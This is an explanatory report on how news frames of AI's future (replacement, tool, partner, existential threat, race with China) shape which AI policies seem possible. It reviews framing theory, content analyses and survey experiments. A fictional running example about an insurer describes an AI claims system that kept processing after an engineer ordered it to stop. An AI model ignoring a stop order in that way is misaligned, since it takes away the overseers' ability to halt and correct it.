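# How Media Framing of AI Futures Affects Which AI Policies Seem Possible

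## What a frame is and how it could change policy

News stories present the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in a few recurring ways: as a replacement for workers, a tool that companies use and are responsible for, a colleague, a danger to humanity's survival, or a technology that the United States and China are competing over. Political communication researchers call such patterns frames. For several decades, they have studied how frames in the news affect what people believe about an issue and which policies they support. AI is well suited to this research because legislatures are still deciding what to regulate, and much of the news about AI's future consists of forecasts that nobody can check yet.

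Much of this work uses the definition of framing from Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading of the issue. That reading can include a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A single sentence can include several of these parts, and a text need not include all four. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

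Entman uses "salience" to mean prominence within a text. Pollsters use it to mean how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. From here on, this report uses the word only in the pollsters' sense.

### One story, five frames

Suppose a fictional insurer, Halden Mutual, announces that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) will settle most of its claims from next spring. Reporters have five facts to work with. Halden employs 2,000 claims handlers and expects to keep 600. In a trial, the system refused three valid claims in every hundred. Handlers who worked alongside it closed cases in half the usual time. It once kept processing a batch after an engineer ordered it to stop. A Chinese insurer has been running a comparable system for a year. A short article can lead with only one of these facts, and that choice strongly influences the rest of the article.

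| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy it makes obvious | Remedy it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,400 people lose their work | An employer swapping wages for software | Unfair: staff pay for the owners' gain | Retraining, income support, a tax on automation | A right of appeal for customers |
| Tool | Customers lose money they are owed | Managers who deployed the system without enough checks | Negligent: the firm answers for its instruments | Audits, liability, human review of refusals | Limits on building more capable systems |
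| Partner | Staff and system do not yet work well together | Poor training and an unclear division of work | Promising, if trust grows with experience | Staff training, rules on handing cases to a person | Protection for the jobs that go |
| Existential threat | People may lose control of systems that ignore a stop order | Developers who build faster than they learn to control | Reckless: everyone bears the risk | Licences for the most capable systems, or a pause | Compensation for customers and staff |
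| Race | A Chinese competitor is ahead | Slow adoption and heavy rules at home | Falling behind fails the nation | Subsidies, export controls, lighter regulation | An agreement with China to slow down |

All five articles could be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with different views of a licensing law for advanced AI. After the existential-threat article, the law seems like the obvious thing to do. After the race article, it looks like a handicap the country would be imposing on itself. The replacement article gives readers no reason to think about licensing at all, and this effect is easy to overlook because nobody has argued against the law. Entman held that omissions may matter as much as inclusions in guiding an audience.

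A frame can suggest a remedy without logically implying it. A columnist could start from the race with China and conclude that the two governments should negotiate. Real articles also don't divide neatly by frame. How often each frame appears has to be measured, and it varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found more cautionary lessons in North American stories than in those from China, India or the Middle East.

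### Wording, emphasis and attention

The word "framing" has two rather different meanings. One is equivalence framing, which means describing the same facts in different words. The standard demonstration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. As Entman reports the results, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. For Halden, the equivalent choice would be between writing that the system "pays 97% of valid claims" and writing that it "wrongly refuses 3%".

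Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about the same issue, and all five Halden articles use it. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses smoking to show how it differs from equivalence framing. "Quitting will lengthen your life" and "continuing will shorten it" are equivalent because they state the same fact. A warning about the smoker's own health and a warning about the family's health differ in emphasis because they concern different facts.

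This difference has led some scholars to doubt that emphasis framing should count as framing. In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue that when two texts contain different facts, readers' opinions may differ because one text makes the better argument. They argue that counting such ordinary persuasion as framing makes framing effects look more widespread and powerful than they are. They want researchers to drop the general label and say which kind of framing they mean. Kunjar and colleagues reply, in effect, that strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do.

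The reply seems right for questions about policy, because anyone asking whether race stories lower support for regulation cares about the whole story, including its facts. But the objection still limits what an experiment can show. If respondents read that an AI system ignored a stop order and then favour licensing, they may have given more weight to a worry they already had, or they may have learned something new.

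Framing also differs from agenda-setting, which is the effect of coverage on how important people think an issue is. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the voters' priorities matched those of the news media. They argued that readers learn how important an issue is from the amount of coverage and where it appears. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) write that agenda-setting concerns "whether we think about an issue", while framing concerns "how we think about it".

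In theory, agenda-setting and framing also work through different mechanisms. Agenda-setting works through accessibility, meaning that an issue comes to mind more easily when people have recently heard a lot about it. Framing works through applicability, which means the audience accepts a connection between two ideas. Scheufele and Tewksbury's example is a news report suggesting that tax policy should be judged by its effect on unemployment. Exposure alone may make an issue more salient, but a frame probably needs some attention from the reader. So a month of AI headlines could move AI up the list of national concerns without changing opinion on licensing. People could also change their minds about licensing while still ranking AI far below the cost of living.

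### Opinion as a weighted sum

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), describe the effect of an emphasis frame with a piece of algebra from psychology, the expectancy-value model:

A = Σ vᵢ · wᵢ

A is a person's attitude to a proposal. Each consideration i has a value vᵢ, which is how good or bad the proposal looks in that respect, and a weight wᵢ, which is how much the consideration counts in the overall judgement. The weights add up to 1.

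Suppose a voter is thinking about a law that would require a licence to train the most capable AI systems. She scores each consideration from −5 to +5. Then she reads a story about the race with China. She learns nothing new from it, but it leaves her thinking more about national rivalry.

| Consideration | Value (v) | Weight before | v · w before | Weight after | v · w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
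| Prevents serious accidents | +4 | 0.45 | +1.80 | 0.25 | +1.00 |
| Delays useful products | −1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Helps China to get ahead | −3 | 0.35 | −1.05 | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| **Attitude (A)** | | | **+0.55** | | **−0.95** |

She began as a mild supporter of the law and ends as an opponent because she now gives more weight to its effect on the race, relative to its safety benefits. She still thinks as well of the safety benefits and as badly of the effect on the race as she did before.

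Persuasion in the usual sense changes the values. Suppose the voter now learns that export controls on chips will keep Chinese developers well behind with or without the law, and her score for the China consideration rises from −3 to −1. Even with the same weights she had after the race story, A is 1.00 − 0.15 − 0.60 = +0.25, and she supports the law again.

Because the weights sum to 1, A is a weighted average of the values and must lie between the lowest and the highest. A person who sees only advantages in licensing therefore cannot turn against it through reweighting alone, however many race stories she reads. Frames should have the most effect on people with mixed feelings, and those who switch from support to opposition will be people who started near zero. That group may be large on a subject as new as AI licensing, but it may also include many people who lack the considerations that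 a frame would need to reweight. Scheufele and Tewksbury point out that a frame will fail if the audience does not understand the idea it applies and the story does not explain it.

The model is a simplification, and researchers can rarely check it directly because surveys normally record only the final answer, A, and not v or w. A fall in support for licensing could therefore reflect changed weights, changed values or both, which is another form of Cacciatore and colleagues' complaint. The weights may also return to their earlier levels as time passes or if the voter meets a competing frame the next day.

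### Who gets the blame

The diagnosis of cause, one of Entman's four functions, has its own research tradition, which goes back to Shanto Iyengar's experiments with television news. Iyengar's 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?* covered crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair. The experiments compared episodic stories, which show an issue through a particular person or event, with thematic stories, which present general evidence such as trends and background conditions. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) likens the two formats to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens, respectively, and notes that Iyengar found most coverage of public issues to be episodic.

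The format affected whom viewers held responsible. According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of the findings, people blamed failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy after thematic stories. After episodic stories about poverty, they were more likely to blame the poor. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance on episodic stories directs attention to private actors and weakens the accountability of officials.

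An episodic story about Halden would follow one claims handler, aged 54, through her last week at work. A thematic story would report how many insurance jobs have been lost nationally and what unemployment benefits cover. If Iyengar's pattern holds, readers of the profile should be more likely to wonder why she never retrained, and readers of the statistics more likely to ask what the government is doing. Many journalists would expect the opposite, and so did Ronald Reagan when he complained about television interviews with "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job.

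The evidence for the pattern is weaker than its fame suggests. *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) notes that Iyengar used real television reports, so the episodic and thematic versions differed in language, images and much else besides the presence of an individual. The results also varied considerably by issue. The claim that blaming someone leads people to want a different policy rested mainly on correlations. Separate experiments that changed only whether a victim had a name found that people offer *more* help to one identified person than to a group with the same affliction.

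Ostfeld and Mutz tried to reconcile the two with an experiment on immigration policy in a national sample of white Americans. A story with a named victim raised support for policies that would help the victim, compared with the same story without one, but only when the victim closely resembled the respondent. When the victim was dissimilar, the story with a named victim lowered support. The choice of whose job to feature therefore matters in stories about AI and work. Profiles of a laid-off radiologist and a laid-off call-centre worker could move the same reader's support for a policy in opposite directions.

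A story can also shift blame by offering a different explanation for the same event. In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) designed a survey experiment around the closing of General Motors factories in the United States and Canada. They considered explanations familiar from the press: foreign competition, costly government policies, changing markets, and an outside shock such as Covid-19. They argue that such explanations change whom the public blames, which in turn changes the policies people want and the incentives politicians face. More recently, AI has also become a familiar explanation for layoffs.

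### What makes a policy possible

A policy is "possible" only if it meets three separate conditions: people can think of it, enough of the public supports it, and decision-makers are willing to take it up. Licensing for advanced AI might win 70% support in a poll that explains the idea, even if few respondents would have named it unprompted, and it might still never come to a vote. A poll question that mentions licensing is a poor test of whether people would think of it themselves. An open question about what the government should do would be a better test.

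Entman gives an example of a policy option that never became thinkable in public. In the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, American political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage then offered two remedies, immediate war or immediate sanctions probably followed by war. Other proposals were not newsworthy by conventional standards, so they got no publicity and won few supporters. Elites therefore felt no pressure to widen the debate.

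The Overton window is the best-known image for the limits of what is politically possible. Joseph Overton developed it in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Russell (2006), in an essay for the centre, pictures every policy on an issue arranged along an upright yardstick from one extreme to the other. Overton's own scale ran from more government intervention to less. The window is the stretch of the yardstick that is politically possible at a given time, which the Mackinac Center defines as the policies a politician can support without jeopardising re-election. Overton's favourite example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s no politician there could seriously contemplate charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. By 2006 they were well established, and in 2011 the legislature voted to phase out the cap on their number.

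The window theory comes from the Mackinac Center, whose stated aim is to move the window, and a single success story cannot show that public opinion changed before policy did. The theory also treats public support and politicians' willingness as nearly the same thing, because it assumes politicians rarely go beyond what voters accept. The center's president has called it "a rare and special case" for politicians to move the window themselves. In Entman's Gulf War example, however, elites narrow the options before the public hears of them. So when media coverage and policy resemble each other, either may have shaped the other.

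Overton's single scale of government intervention also suits AI policy badly. Export controls on chips and licences for developers would both sit towards the interventionist end, but describing AI development as a race makes export controls look urgent and licences look foolish.

### From coverage to decision

News frames can change AI policy through public opinion only if several things happen in sequence. News coverage has to use a frame. The frame has to change what people believe about AI, or how much weight they give to what they already believe. That change has to alter which policies they prefer. Some of them then have to act on those preferences by voting, writing to a representative, giving money or joining a campaign. Finally, decision-makers have to respond.

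A frame's effect on policy can shrink at each step. Suppose a story changes the beliefs of 20 in every 100 readers, 10 of those 20 come to prefer a different policy, and one of those 10 acts on it. If a million people read the story, 10,000 would act, which could mean many letters to a legislature, but a single article in a busy news week may have no effect. Legislators and their staff also follow the news, so a frame can influence them directly.

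Researchers study coverage by classifying large numbers of articles. To study beliefs and policy preferences, they mainly use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. A control group reads nothing or something neutral. Because assignment is random, the groups should resemble each other in age, party and prior opinion, so researchers can attribute a sufficiently large difference in their answers to the texts. Suppose that 1,000 people read a story about an AI race and 1,000 read nothing, and that 55% of the readers support licensing, compared with 62% of the control group. The estimated effect is a fall of 7 percentage points, and with groups of that size, the margin of error puts the fall between about 3 and 11 points.

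When respondents answer on a scale, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a drop in the average from 4.5 to 4.2 is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the story is then at about the 42nd percentile of the control group. This is a modest shift that most people would not notice in conversation.

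In a preregistered study, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which stops them from trying twenty comparisons and publishing only the one that worked. Preregistration also makes null results (findings of no reliable effect) easier to interpret, but a null result does not prove that the effect is zero. A margin of error from −2 to +2 percentage points rules out any large effect of that text on those respondents, while one from −10 to +12 is too wide to show much.

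## Which AI futures the news presents

Any count of frames in the news depends partly on how researchers classify articles. Large studies of AI coverage have mostly counted topics, risks, tone or morals. They have not counted the five frames from the Halden example, so any estimate of the balance between those frames is partly inference.

### How researchers find frames in text

The oldest method is hand coding. Researchers read a sample of articles, write a codebook that defines each frame, and have at least two people apply it separately to the same articles. Raw agreement between the coders can be misleading. If each of them marks a frame in a random 10% of articles, they will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both left the article unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

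κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 91% of articles, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers usually want a κ above 0.6.

Kunjar and colleagues compared methods on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers looked for seven frames in 100 articles. Their agreement (κ) rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.84 in the second, after they had discussed their disagreements. Discussion makes coding more consistent, but it can also lead both coders to the same misreading. A known danger is the "coder frame", which reflects what the coders expected to find. Hand coding is slow, so the samples tend to be small.

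A topic model handles far more text. It groups words or articles by statistical patterns, and a researcher then labels each group. But articles on the same topic can frame it differently. The words "jobs", "automation" and "workers" could come from an article that blames employers or from one that tells workers to retrain. In the mpox test, a topic model's groups overlapped with four of the seven hand-coded frames, but they were only lists of keywords, with no cause, judgement or remedy.

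Language models can follow a codebook written in ordinary English, or summarise the lesson of a story. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a κ of 0.63 on the mpox frames, slightly higher than the human coders reached in their first round, while two models that anyone can download scored about 0.5. The models did poorly on several frames that people had also found difficult. Stronger models have come out since, but a better model does not settle which answer is right when two careful readers disagree. The output also changes with the wording of the instructions, so a researcher could keep rewriting a prompt until it gave the result they wanted.

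Whatever their method, research teams tend to draw up their own lists of frames, which makes their findings hard to combine. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes sorting the frames on any list into four categories: how journalists conceive of a technology, how new it seems, what using it is like, and how journalists evaluate it.

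### From productivity to risk

Before chatbots became popular, AI news was largely business news. Piper and Pearman cite several early studies, including *Framing artificial intelligence in American newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), that found far more coverage of productivity and efficiency than of governance or ethics. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets and found that most articles were tied to industry concerns. Outlets often presented AI as a competent solution to public problems.

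The news did raise ethical questions, but Nguyen and Hekman (2024), among others, found that it tended to treat them as practical or procedural matters. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2024) described American newspapers as moving between two pictures of AI, a "helping hand" and a "Frankenstein". Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied how ChatGPT changed media narratives and found that they grew more negative.

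Some of the new coverage was about catastrophe. For the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI articles from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three. Magalhães and Smit found that the coverage presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as unknown, a pattern they call "open-ended technological inevitability". They reject the usual complaint that journalists simply hyped AI.

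In the more recent counts, AI coverage is more often positive than negative, and risk does not dominate it. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classified 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, leaving about three-quarters neutral. Headlines with a strong frame leaned towards opportunity, and two of the five main themes were stocks and market growth. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that the media-intelligence company Carma studied 12,000 articles published by 500 outlets in 2025 and found 57% positive. It also reports that in most of the markets surveyed, the media overstated how excited the public was.

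These figures are not directly comparable with one another or with the older ones. A headline has less room for tone than an article, and a story about a chipmaker's record profits may count as positive without presenting any view of AI's long-term future. Still, risk stories probably became more common while business stories continued to outnumber them.

### Cautionary lessons in four regions

Piper and Pearman's study compares regions by the lesson each article implies. They searched twelve English-language outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" between 1 January 2022 and 9 September 2024 and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. To remove irrelevant articles, they had GPT-4o name each article's three central topics and kept only those with AI among them. This filter had an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1 on 100 articles they had labelled by hand. F1 combines the share of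 selected articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that the filter finds. The filter kept 8,924 articles. The researchers also drew 1,000 rejected articles from each region for comparison.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then summarized the moral of every article in one sentence and reduced that sentence to a few keywords. Each article got one of eight prompts, chosen at random, so that no single wording could determine the results. Articles counted as cautionary if their keywords included any of thirteen words, such as "risk", "safety", "accountability" and "trust". Articles with keywords such as "progress", "opportunity" and "growth" counted as stories about innovation.

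The two models agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the overlap between their lists of the most common keywords was 0.32 for the top ten and 0.40 for the top hundred. GPT-4o's odds of producing a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's. Yet human raters who did not know which model had produced the keywords found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. The models can produce different but relevant keywords because one article can support several reasonable morals. The measured share of cautionary stories therefore depends heavily on the model, so comparisons between regions are more trustworthy than the share for any one region.

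North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from China, India and the Middle East. They were also more negative in general. The models rated 33.1% of North American AI articles as negative, compared with about 13% to 15% in the other regions. They rated 40.8% of the comparison articles as negative in North America and between 14.9% and 24.5% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. North American outlets still differed from those in China and India, but were no longer distinguishable from those in the Middle East.

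Piper and Pearman take this as a sign that North American caution about AI is part of a wider habit of negative reporting. The comparison articles give that explanation some support, but the adjustment from 15.1 to 5.0 is weaker evidence than it appears. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts for tone were about how the story represented AI, not how negative the story was overall. A story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so holding tone constant would shrink the gap even if North American journalists were specifically worried about AI. The prompts are also hard to interpret for comparison articles that barely discuss AI. Piper and Pearman note that their analysis cannot establish cause.

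The study also cannot distinguish the five frames from one another. "Responsibility" might come from a story about an insurer that failed to audit its software, and "risk" from a story about human extinction or overpriced shares. The corpus is narrow too. Its North American sources are three American newspapers and one Canadian one, and its Chinese sources are the state-run *China Daily* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, both in English. Because the articles end in September 2024, the study cannot show whether the regional pattern has lasted.

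An earlier comparison used different methods and also found North American news relatively negative. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) applied topic modelling and sentiment analysis to newspapers in 12 countries from 2010 to 2023. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, they identified nine major frames, the most common being business and economic impact, and found significant differences between the global North and South. Bárbara Mota also found significant differences between the two in 6,829 articles published by twelve newspapers between 2010 and 2024, according to Freie Universität Berlin (2026).

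### Which risks, in which outlets

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked only at harms. The researchers gathered online articles in English from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o summarised the negative effects of AI in each article and sorted them into seven categories of risk. On a hand-labelled sample of 300, the sorting had an F1 score of 0.90. The final set contained 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. For each of four categories, the table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned it. An article could mention several categories.

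| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |

Socioeconomic harm, which includes inequality, was the most common category in the United States and South Africa. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, was the most common in the other four countries. About 20% of the American articles mentioned failures of AI safety, but that category covers both chatbots with weak safeguards and the end of civilisation, so the share of stories about existential risk must be lower. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they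 wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free websites.

Allaham and colleagues grouped US outlets by political leaning. Socioeconomic harm appeared most often in centre-right outlets, at 40.2% of articles, compared with 36.7% in left-wing outlets and 25.7% in right-wing ones. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of articles, against 24.9% for left-wing outlets. This seems to be largely because the two groups had different harms in mind. Right-wing articles complained of chatbots biased against conservatives and of an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing articles described mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

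These are the same category of risk, but they suggest different culprits and different laws. In stories about AI safety, left-wing outlets wrote about systems that did not work well enough, while right-wing outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including loss of control and extinction. These contrasts rest on selected examples, though, and right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

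### The policies that articles mention

None of these studies counts how often articles mention particular policy measures, such as licensing or liability, so they cannot show which ones the news leaves out.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They mapped words so that those used in similar ways lay close together, then looked for clusters. In the news, the clusters included job replacement, retraining, ethical guidelines, international agreements and the rise of China. On Twitter, they included job replacement, European law and existential risk, whose nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Overall, the news gave relatively more space to components such as smart-home devices,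 and Twitter to social issues.

The clusters are only "atomic frames", Anthis and colleagues' term for building blocks that different people can combine to suit their interests. The label "international agreements", for instance, is based on words such as "bilateral" and "two countries", which could come from a trade story that mentions AI once. The published list is also a selection, so a topic missing from it may still have appeared in either medium.

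Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. From the interviews and the text, they identified three debates. The first is whether to build AI by writing rules or by letting abilities emerge from large-scale training. The second is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a coworker or companion (the tool and partner frames). The third is how to use AI, and especially whether to speed up or slow down its development. The interviewees had trouble deciding who was responsible for harm and most often blamed the data, which leaves legislators with nobody obvious to regulate.

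Other studies suggest that the news has narrowed the options by treating public decisions as secondary. The Reuters Institute concluded that British outlets presented AI mainly as a private commercial concern and undercut the role of public action. Magalhães and Smit's finding about inevitability suggests the same about later coverage. If AI is inevitable, a government can prepare for it but has no reason to consider refusing it. Magalhães argues that newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

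### Who supplies the frames

Journalists usually write about AI with the help of people who build, sell, govern or study it. In the British coverage from 2018, a third of articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, that was six times as many as were based on government sources and nearly twice as many as were based on academic ones. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of articles. A team in Canada found a similar pattern, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

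In *The New York Times*, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*. The remaining third included people from government, universities and civil society. The people the newspaper called experts on what a system could do typically came from industry, while it tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever the substance of their claims. In Carma's study of 2025 coverage, chief executives were the most visible group of commentators and the most consistently positive, which suggests that little has changed.

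Who writes the news matters, as well as who is quoted in it. *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) found that Western authors dominated the coverage it examined in African news media and consistently focused on technical and economic matters. Most articles appeared in the technology (36%) or business (19%) section.

Counting sources doesn't show which frame each one supplied. Executives promote AI as a useful tool, but technologists and company leaders have also signed public warnings about extinction, and companies and officials have both helped create the story of a race with China. The better-supported conclusion is that people with a commercial stake in AI have had unusual influence over several competing frames, including some that appear critical of the industry.

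### Strong and weak narratives

*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) sorts stories about AI by the kind of system they imagine. A strong narrative gives AI human or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or superintelligence. A weak narrative is about how systems with a limited job, such as translation software or a voice assistant, work and what consequences they have. "Weak" describes the imagined technology, not the story's influence. Both kinds appear in fact and fiction, since news reports can speculate about thinking machines and a thriller can be about a voice assistant.

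Bory and colleagues' main example from the news is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's language model LaMDA in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient. After Google dismissed the claim, Lemoine went public, *The Washington Post* covered the story, and his claim was debated internationally. Bory and colleagues point out that the publicity may also have helped Google, because a program that could convince a Google engineer it was sentient must have seemed impressive.

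They describe a pattern in policy documents as "strong in the framing and weak in the detail". A draft report for a European Parliament committee suggested thinking of AI as "the fifth element after air, earth, water and fire". The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines AI as a machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs, and lists high-risk uses such as biometrics, education and border control. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, found much the same pattern in eight World Health Organization reports on future technologies from 2021 to 2024. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductory passages, where they justified the urgency of the exercise. The rest of the text dealt with particular uses of AI in health care and problems such as poor data and bias.

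Bory and colleagues want weak narratives to take up more of the public debate because they fear that talk of superintelligence draws attention and resources away from present harms. But their own examples fit poorly with that fear. If dramatic introductions lead to detailed rules about existing systems, strong narratives may have helped to get those rules written. Neither paper tests which account is right, and experiments would be needed to show whether strong narratives distract people.

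The distinction is also dated. Bory and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every existing AI system was limited to a specific domain, which is a poor description of today's general-purpose models. The story of Halden's claims system, which keeps running after an engineer orders it to stop, should count as weak because it is about an existing program with a limited job, but its subject is whether people can control AI.

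### The stories that experts miss

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which stories they thought dominated discussion of AI and which were missing. It sorts the dominant stories into four kinds. The positive stories were either overly optimistic or treated AI as magic. The negative ones were either "existentially spectacular", with machines surpassing humanity, or about threats to people's own livelihoods and safety.

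The missing stories were mostly more ordinary. Interviewees mentioned cooking, cleaning, gardening, friendship, care for the elderly, conservation and making music. They also mentioned social justice and economic policies such as universal basic income. Chubb and colleagues argue that stories about what people might want from AI in everyday life get less coverage because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising revenue.

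These interviews show what experts believed. Chubb and colleagues say they did not study media coverage itself, and their questions assumed that some narratives were dominant. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and at least one of the gaps has since narrowed. In Allaham and colleagues' data, discrimination appears in about a fifth of American articles on AI's harms. The same data better support the complaint about everyday life. The least covered category, at 9.3% of articles, was risks that arise when people use AI, including relying on it too much and losing control over their own decisions.

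## AI as a replacement for workers

The Halden story about 1,400 lost jobs suggested retraining, income support and a tax on automation. Real proposals for an economy with less human work include similar measures. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) lists universal basic income, universal basic capital, guaranteed public jobs and retraining funds. Other possible responses are legal limits on automation and stronger unions.

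These remedies rest on different assumptions about the problem. Retraining helps only if displaced workers can find other jobs. A basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, would support them even if there were no other jobs. A robot tax raises money and makes automation more expensive, a legal limit prevents some automation, and a union gives workers a say in how it happens. So a news story can convince readers that jobs are disappearing without giving them a reason to prefer any one remedy.

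*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists anxiety about automation among the main reasons basic income is popular. The paper also warns that the policy is expensive and could reduce productivity and labour supply, although some version may become necessary if machines take over nearly all work. If anxiety drives support for basic income, stories about AI replacing workers should increase that support, but experiments have produced mixed results.

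### Forecasts and news stories

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, tested the simplest replacement story, a forecast, on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The texts differed only in when this "transformative AI" would arrive: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no timeline. Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies, including a basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

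The experiment drew on construal level theory, which holds that how distant an event seems affects how people judge its risks. A forecast for 2026 should therefore have caused more alarm than one for 2060, but it did not. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast worried more about technological unemployment than the control group did, but their policy preferences did not differ from the control group's.

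*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that only the group given the most distant date, 2060, was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more credible. In March 2024, a forecast for 2026 was less than three years away, and many people could look around their workplace and dismiss it.

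This is plausible, but the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. There may also be nothing to explain, because one group can pass the threshold for statistical significance while two others narrowly miss it, even if the three hardly differ. With three comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to about one in seven. If credibility is the right explanation, journalists who lead with the most dramatic date may cause the least worry. A forecast for 2030 may sound more believable now than it did in 2024.

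The null result on policy is evidence against large effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones. If the four groups were equal in size and half of the control group supported a policy, the margin of error for the difference between the control group and the other three groups combined would be about 4.6 percentage points. An experiment like that would usually detect a seven-point shift but often miss a three-point shift.

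Most people hear about automation through particular events, such as a company laying off staff. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) describes an experiment in which 2,977 Americans read a short newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer cutting a fifth of its workforce. One version gave no reason. Another said machines would take over part of production and many employees would probably become unemployed or have to accept lower pay. On average, mentioning the machines made no difference to support for retraining, financial help for displaced workers, taxes on firms or regulation of them. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

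Everyone in Ladreit's experiment read about layoffs, so the null result means that robots added nothing to whatever effect the layoffs had. Earlier experiments instead compared an automation story with a text in which nobody lost a job. In one, according to Ladreit, Nicole Wu found that an automation story made people more supportive of restricting companies' use of new technology. That effect may have come from the layoffs, the machines or both.

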